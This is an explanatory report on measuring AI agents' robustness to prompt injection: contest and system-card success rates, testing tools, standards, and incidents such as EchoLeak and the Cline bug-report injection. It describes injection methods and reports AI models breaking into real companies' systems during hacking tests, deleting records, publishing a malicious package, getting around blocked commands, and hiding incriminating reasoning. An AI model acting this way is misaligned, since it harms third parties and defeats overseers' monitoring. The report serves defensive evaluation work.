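Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Claude models had the next lowest rates, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Across all 13 models, those with higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against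 Kimi.

The headline rates leave out harmful actions that the agent admitted to. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the target action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 passed the second judge in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so its 0.5% rate implies that it acted in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant to a user whose files have been sent to a stranger, although an honest closing message gives the user a chance to react.

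Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on computer-using agents and 2.51% on coding agents. Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents resisted attacks better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios made agents look more vulnerable than they are.

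Participants chose their own targets, which could have biased the rankings. To prevent anyone from targeting a particular company, the organisers gave the models random aliases for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and a model's attack success rate had no clear relationship to how many people attacked it. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the team can't rule out that their habits affected the results. Another possible source of bias is that Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the contest and advised on its design. However, the aliases make favouritism by participants unlikely, and Claude models had also led in the 2025 challenge.

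The team also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. A defender choosing a small test set would therefore do better to use attacks that worked on the strongest model than attacks that worked on the weakest. The team also found five families of nearly identical attacks, including one of 63 attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the families each came from a single person, so part of what looks like a shared weakness of the models may be a few participants reusing a good idea. Zorz described the same kind of repetition in automated attack tools.

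### What a rate of 0.5% means to a persistent attacker

Opus 4.5's 0.5% sounds nearly safe. But suppose an attacker can try 200 times, and each try independently has a 0.5% chance. By the formula for repeated tries, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, 11 tries would be enough for roughly the same chance. Two hundred emails cost an attacker almost nothing.

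The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. The Arena's data suggest that the first assumption is wrong. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have had about a 20% chance (0.995^324) of surviving, and about seven would have been expected to survive. In fact 24 did, and all the successes came from the other 13.

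Suppose instead that those 13 scenarios are equally easy to break, that the other 24 are unbreakable, and that participants spread their attempts evenly. The chance per try is then about 1.4% in the 13 and zero elsewhere. For 200 tries at a scenario picked at random, the chance of success is

(13/37) × (1 − 0.986^200) ≈ 0.33

An attacker who knows which 13 scenarios to pick has a 94% chance of success, while one who needs one of the other 24 has no chance. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but the average of 0.5% doesn't describe either group.

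Attempts influence one another because participants learn from failure and copy what works. For every model, the number of successes still grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas when the contest ended. The average success rate no longer matters much once someone has found a working attack. When the researchers replayed attacks on the model they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who sends such an attack to many users of the same agent can therefore expect far more than one success in 200.

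An informal contest in 2026 gives a reason for caution in the other direction. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, we would expect 30 successes. With none, the rate for attacks like theirs was probably below 0.05%.

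The model was newer than Opus 4.5, and its instructions explicitly forbade revealing the secret or running commands in response to an email. The attackers also had a single goal, which the agent may have been almost certain not to fulfil, like the goals in the 24 unbroken scenarios. A per-attempt rate from one contest can't simply be multiplied by the number of emails somebody might send to a different agent.

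### More knowledge than a real attacker, but only one turn

Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an injection, and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. A real attacker would have to guess what the user had asked for, or find out separately. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around the models, so a finished product might stop some of these attacks.

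"Upper bound" is accurate for the attackers' knowledge but less so for their skill, since the rates average over beginners and experts. The rates also exclude attacks that the agent disclosed. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, for a fair comparison with those without one. This might have made them easier to fool, as 35% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

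The participants were also restricted in ways that real attackers aren't. They controlled part of one email, file or web page, and the agent had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. They couldn't plant a second message that built on the first, or wait for the user to make a request that was more useful to the attack. The Arena therefore didn't test escalation over several turns, and a scenario with one target action gives little information about harm that accumulates over a chain of harmless-looking requests. The 2025 challenge had at least let hostile users continue a conversation over several turns.

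The contest also ran each attack on a model only once. Because many successful attacks failed when the team repeated them, some of the failed attacks would presumably have succeeded on a second try. Dziemian and colleagues recommend several trials per attack, which would have been impractical with more than 250,000 attempts.

### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan has kept running the Arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's open model Beam, lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. The later rounds focus on irreversible harm, such as stolen or deleted data and unintended payments.

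Newer models do very well on Gray Swan's benchmarks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on 19 ART scenarios, and that the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. A year earlier, most models had failed in almost every scenario within 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

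The improvement from near-certain failure to near zero is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from familiarity with the attacks. After the Arena contest, Gray Swan gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open models, to help make the company's models more robust. A company that trains on these attacks will probably do better against similar ones in a benchmark, but not necessarily against new ones. A contest with new scenarios is a better test, because participants will look for weaknesses that the training missed.

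Beam's results show how much the choice of measure still matters. Reflection hired Gray Swan to attack the model with Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade made up to 200 attempts per scenario, the same number as in the worked example. Reflection reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded, but that at least one attempt succeeded in most scenarios. Beam had looked much safer against the fixed attack message from AgentDojo, which succeeded 3.1% of the time, or 0.3% when Beam's instructions included a short warning. Reflection advises caution in comparing Beam's results with those of other models, because Shade's developers trained it to inject instructions into Claude models.

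Gray Swan began its largest contest, IPI Black, in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection funded $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out every week until 2 November. The targets were agent products that companies sell, with their protections on, whereas the 2025 Arena contest tested models with the filters off. Success rates from the two won't be directly comparable, since a failed attack in the new contest might have fooled the model but been blocked by a filter.

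*LLMail-Inject* (2025) documents an earlier contest that Microsoft ran with defences switched on. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), one prize-winner describes changing the format of an attack because a defence would have detected the original.

Gray Swan does not appear to have published results from IPI Black yet. A low success rate could reflect a lack of skilled attackers rather than the security of the agents. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. The new version of the platform includes beginners' exercises and training certificates, partly to recruit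 new attackers.

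## Tests by developers and governments, and the standards behind them

Most published data on how well the newest models resist attack come from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. A developer can test what outsiders usually can't, such as the model with its filters switched off. But the developer chooses the attacker, the number of tries and how to count the results, and has often trained the model against similar attacks.

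### OpenAI's scores against its own attacker

News reports in October 2026 said GPT-6 Sol, the model in ChatGPT's paid plans, resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* attributes both figures to the system card OpenAI published on 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

In the direct test, a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or from the company that built the application. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, supplies the attacks in both tests, and the score is the share of queries on which the attack failed. A score of 97.13% means about 29 in every 1,000 attacks succeeded.

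The table gives the percentage of attacks that each of four OpenAI models resisted. Luna is the smaller model in ChatGPT's free version. The jailbreaks are the fixed prompts that attacker models wrote to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards around its products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks, high-risk biology | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
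| Fixed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Direct injection | about 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.79 |
| Indirect injection | 96.23 | 99.79 | 97.13 | 95.80 |

Direct injections almost never worked, even on GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for that model. The models differ more on indirect injection, where the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 0.21% for Astra.

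Luna seems to have become worse at resisting indirect injections. Its score implies that 4.20% of them worked, while TechRepublic reported 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Yet OpenAI wrote in September that Sol and Luna were both substantially more robust to injection than their predecessors. The model or the test may have changed between the reports, in which case the two Luna figures can't be compared.

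A score near 100% against GPT-Red also partly reflects training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections generated by GPT-Red, and the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI scaled up the same approach for Astra.

In a more independent check, Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its early 2026 contests, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader could therefore cite either 0.21% or 8.5% from the same system card as Astra's attack success rate for indirect injection.

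Different ways of counting explain only part of this difference. If attempts were independent, a chance of 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to a single-attempt rate of

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% to about 2.1%. On this rough estimate, Astra is 3.5 times as hard to hijack as GPT-5.6 Sol with Gray Swan's attacks, but 18 times as hard with GPT-Red's. Training against GPT-Red would produce this pattern, though the two sets of attacks differ in other ways too. OpenAI describes the Astra version in Gray Swan's test as "safeguards-enabled" and doesn't describe GPT-5.6 Sol's set-up, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards.

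A success rate also counts all successful injections equally. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulated environments, OpenAI's red team found some successful injections that copied themselves into the agent's emails, files and Slack posts. One such injection could reach every other agent that reads those messages or files.

### Harmful actions in ordinary work

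Some of the tests in Astra's system card cover how an agent acts when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave the model tasks in realistic email, messaging, project-management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, but an agent could easily make a payment or share data without authorisation.

OpenAI ran the tasks with and without its confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent should stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often the agents caused harm, in percent.

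| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Some individual rates are higher than the overall one, presumably because each covers only the tasks where that harm could occur. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half with no change to the model. It made little difference to Astra, which leaked data about as often with the policy as without it.

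In another test, an agent doing a browsing task finds a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. In the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, it tried to communicate there 84% of the time and carried out the unauthorised instructions 52% of the time. The corresponding rates were 26% and 11% for GPT-6 Sol, and 27% and 0% for Astra. GPT-6 Sol's 11% is nearly four times its failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect injections, so a high score on one set of planted instructions is limited evidence of how a model will handle others.

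OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. An advantage of this test is that it used real work, but a judge identified misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

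Models may also behave better because they notice that they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained a similar improvement in GPT-6 Sol, which received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for its predecessor. After OpenAI removed every task on which any of the three models had said it suspected a test, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer flags, almost the same reduction as before. However, this check misses cases where a model suspects a test without saying so. OpenAI also reports that models sometimes mistake a test's obstacles for a prompt injection, which makes the results harder to apply to real use.

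Even one developer's figures for the same model can change. In one test, a second model blocks an agent's command, and OpenAI counts how often the agent tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in early September and in 7.3% after OpenAI slightly revised the test that month. By 17 November, OpenAI had also published *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Comparisons between models in one card are usually sound because OpenAI reruns the older models, but comparisons between cards are much less reliable.

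### Anthropic, Google and Reflection

Anthropic tests its agents with Gray Swan's Shade and reports attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates varied greatly by setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

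In coding tests of later Claude models, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The tests used adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied doesn't specify whether the 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 56%. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents.

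The largest reported improvement is on the ART benchmark, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AISI. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. Because all three models faced the same benchmark, this comparison is better evidence of progress than one between two companies' system cards.

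In Reflection's headline safety results for its open model Beam, which cover conversation, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over turns and kinds of harm. However, Reflection built Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and agents, and Shade broke it in most scenarios when allowed up to 200 attempts. The abstract reports the conversation results but omits Shade's.

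For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best comparison is the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, in which a group of attacking agents succeeded in 34% of scenarios. These are the main results for agents side by side:

| Target | Attacks | Tries | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Counted per query | Not specified | 0.21% of queries |
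| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Gray Swan attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Shade, adaptive | 200 per scenario | On | 57.1% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 cooperating agents, adaptive | 320 per scenario | Off | 34% of scenarios |
| Beam | AgentDojo's fixed message | One per case | None besides the prompt | 3.1% of cases |

The last column can't be used to rank the models. Beam's better score, 3.1% against Gemini's 34%, came from a test with one old message, whereas Gemini's attacker could revise its work hundreds of times. Ranking these models would require a test with the same attacker, budget and safeguards.

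### Government tests of agent hijacking

CAISI built its hijacking test on AgentDojo. In this test, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran the test in early 2025 on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AISI to develop new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

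The target was the same in both cases, so the increase of 70 percentage points measures how weak the stock attacks were. The testers developed the new attacks on one group of user tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks are less likely to have worked only because of details in the original tasks. They also added more serious attack goals to AgentDojo, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk and sending phishing emails.

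CAISI used hijacking tests again in September 2025 to compare models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the US frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak with openly harmful text requests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of them and the US models with 8%. DeepSeek's model therefore did worse on both the agent and text tests, by almost the same ratio. A single comparison between one weak model and several strong ones can't show that text scores predict agent scores in general, but it suggests that a model with very poor text scores is a bad choice for an agent.

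The UK AISI has also tested models before release. OpenAI included two AISI evaluations in Astra's system card, one of the model's alignment and one of how well people can monitor it. Governments have no comparable power to make every developer hand over a model, so the usefulness of these tests depends partly on what access a company grants and what it agrees to publish.

### What the open tools can see

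A company that uses a model in its own product can't rely on the developer's system card, because the company adds its own tools and permissions. It can run its own tests with well-known free software such as PyRIT, garak and Inspect.

Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) sends sets of hostile prompts to a target, continues the attack over several turns, scores the replies and keeps a log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes how to test for tool misuse with it. The tester sorts the replies into refusals, compliance and ambiguous cases, then calculates the rate of each. Because PyRIT runs as ordinary Python code, a company can repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a filter.

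PyRIT doesn't by itself observe tool calls. If an agent replies that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can score the reply but can't check whether the agent did it. A promise to take an action that the agent has no tool for would wrongly count as a success for the attacker. If the agent acts first and refuses afterwards, as some agents in DTap did, the result would wrongly count as a refusal.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording the agent's real tool calls separately and comparing them with its replies. This is good advice, but it means each company must build the most important part of an agent's test itself. The records come from the company's own agent software and cloud systems, so two companies that both report a PyRIT score may have checked very different things.

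Garak, which Nvidia maintains, works more like the scanners that security teams run against websites. It is a quick way to find known weaknesses: it sends a large library of known attacks and uses detectors to check the replies for signs of failure. A tester can point it at an agent instead of a bare model, but the standard detectors still check the text in the replies.

Inspect, from the UK AISI, goes further by letting a tester give the model tools, run it inside an isolated computer and write a scoring program that examines the files it leaves behind. AgentDojo and AgentHarm both have versions for it. However, Inspect is a framework for running tests and doesn't come with a general-purpose attacker, so the quality of a test depends on the tasks and attacks that people add. None of these testing tools makes a simulated mailbox behave like a company's real one, with its own access rules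 and years of old messages.

### Common names and common tests

Standards bodies have made the most progress on vocabulary. In December 2025, the software-security non-profit OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, poisoned memory, failures that spread from one agent to others, and rogue agents. A tester who covers only hostile prompts can use the list to see what else to examine. But OWASP sets no common test cases or acceptable success rate, so two companies can both report that they tested for tool misuse after using entirely different tasks.

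NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its 2024 guidance on generative AI recommends red-teaming. Both are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, goes further because an outside body can certify a company against it. The certificate covers how the company manages AI risks, such as whether it assesses them and assigns responsibility, so a certified company could still have an agent that is easy to hijack.

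Agreeing on a test set is harder. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has come closest for chatbots with its AILuminate benchmark. A jailbreak version from October 2025 first measures how safely a system answers hazardous prompts, then applies known jailbreaks to the prompts and measures again. MLCommons calls the drop in score the resilience gap. It distinguishes a system that jailbreaks weaken from one that was already unsafe, which an attack success rate alone can't do. But AILuminate scores only replies, not an agent's tool calls.

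For agents, AgentDojo is the closest thing to a common test set, but strong models now resist its stock attack almost completely. Gray Swan's ART benchmark contains harder attacks but is private, so outsiders have to trust the published score. But a high score on a public test set may only mean that the developer trained on it. A trusted body could keep the attacks secret and run them on every model under the same conditions, but it would need access to those models and a budget to keep writing new attacks.

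### Legal requirements and outside audits

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest binding duty to test models. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must evaluate it and document adversarial testing. The Act refers to standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. That standard is hard to meet for agents, because no standard protocol for testing them exists yet.

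The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The code comes closer to requiring tests of tool use than the other documents here. It calls for signatories to adapt the model's tools and surrounding software during testing, and to match the tools the model will have in its expected use. In many cases it also calls for independent outside evaluators. It leaves the choice of attacks, the number of attempts and the acceptable success rate to the developer, so two companies could comply and still publish figures that are not comparable.

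The code is also about severe, large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. An agent that sends one customer's records to the wrong company could do serious damage that still falls far short of that level of harm. Responsibility for such cases falls more on the business that connects the model to its records. It arises under data protection and security laws, which mostly don't mention red-teaming of agents.

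In the United States, the most recent commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether those standards will require tests of agents with tools. If they don't, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures even though no one had tested what its agent does over a long series of tool calls.

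## Incidents in deployed and live systems

Since 2025, companies and researchers have published detailed accounts of several real failures, which can be used to check all these tests. In most of these failures, testing with a set of hostile text prompts would have revealed at most the first step.

### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's work emails and files. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending its user an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material it had gathered for its answers. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical.

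The attack required no click or download from the user. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the default settings left people vulnerable. Access permissions didn't prevent the attack, because Copilot was reading material that its user was entitled to see.

Several protections had to fail together for the attack described in the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) to work. An email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, and a reply got past a check meant to remove dangerous links. The data then left through a Microsoft service whose web address the security policy trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published its findings, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft says nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled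 data exfiltration*.

A text-prompt test could have found the filter's weakness, since a tester who tried enough differently worded emails would probably have got one through. But a judge reading only Copilot's reply could easily have missed the theft, because the data leaked when other software processed that reply. To find the whole flaw, a tester would have needed the real product and a record of its network traffic.

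The general pattern was already well known. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A reviewer can check for that combination without writing any attacks. Defences that restrict what untrusted data can do are meant to break it up.

### A bug report that led to a software release

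In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an agent running Claude to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* concedes that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

The agent couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache (stored files that speed up repeated jobs) with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who took over the agent could tamper with the cache so that the nightly job, when it used those files, exposed the credentials for publishing software under Cline's name.

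The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no reply. Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, somebody used the credential it had missed to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant, on users' machines. That version stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says no user data was taken.

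Cline explained how somebody could have stolen the credential but didn't establish who did. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report from late January with an injection in its title. The injection was copied from one that Khan had tested in a public copy of Cline's repository. Bargury attributes the theft to the account that filed the report and thinks its owner was probably a bug hunter showing what was possible. The recovered report is good evidence that somebody tried the injection on the live system. The later steps of the attack are less certain, because the attacker had deleted some of the files.

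A test like AgentDojo could have shown that the agent obeyed a hostile bug report, but not the resulting harm, because its mock environments have no cache shared with a release job. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software pipelines, makes this criticism of both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Whether an attack works in a real pipeline depends on details the simulations leave out, such as network rules and each job's exact permissions. Khan's test on a copy of the repository was much closer to the test Cline needed.

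The attack also differs from the laboratory studies of chained calls because it required the model only for the first step, and ordinary software carried out the rest.

### A flaw in the server that connects the tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI assistants to other software. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' assistants manage their websites. In November 2026, Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in this server and compromised 56 customer projects (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*). The attacker went undetected for eight days. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the flaw let the attacker read customers' session tokens, which keep a user logged in and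 work without a password.

No published account of this attack mentions a model being fooled. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI because some steps came seconds apart, but an ordinary script can also work that fast. Testing with hostile prompts would have missed the flaw, while a conventional security test of the server might have found it. The same is true of the fake MCP servers in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), which start their malware before the agent makes its first tool call. Both cases support Sinha and colleagues' argument that attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is AI.

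### Claude models that left their tests

In a third group of incidents, nobody attacked the agent. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The model's task in each test was to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did, because the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were misconfigured. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

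The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies scanning new packages. One exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
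- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched nearby addresses, broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

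A search over hostile prompts would not have covered these incidents, because none of the prompts was hostile. A refusal test would have been little better, since the testers had asked the model to break into the target, and the same command was acceptable against a simulated machine but harmful against a real one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had treated everything they encountered as simulated in their reasoning. By September, the company had revised this view, concluding that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and taken reckless actions to finish their tasks. It regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

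The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the copies had to answer the question, while the original could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But the original described the results as simulated 72% of the time, so ignoring the question explains only a small part of the gap.

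In another experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

A short text test would have made Mythos 5 look safer than it was. The model usually did the right thing when it had to assess one piece of evidence or follow an instruction it had just read, but it did much worse once it was well into a task. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it far more likely to say so, but barely changed how often it went ahead. Only an unambiguous statement made it abandon its original route to PyPI, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

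The research model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging than it did in July, when Anthropic cited it as a possible sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. The test's design contributed to the problem. When the model was given a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its target.

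These experiments are limited because Anthropic relied mostly on language models to classify the replies, and because a replay can begin after the model has already started to misbehave. The company is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the effect of the reminder, than in the individual rates.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time across a group of similar tests, and took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet remains hard to predict.

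Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Setia and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in judges that read an agent's record without inspecting its environment.

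### Similar cases at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its Muse Spark models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

Google's case dates from May but became public in September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others. Google says that in each case the model stopped when it realised the company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information. Anthropic's replays are a reason not to be too reassured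 by a model stopping once.

Irregular says the Google incident involved the same issue as those at the other labs. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google may therefore all stem from one company's set-up, which makes them weak evidence of how often testers make this kind of mistake. They are better evidence of how models behave, because several models from different developers attacked real systems when they had the chance. In a different kind of incident, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

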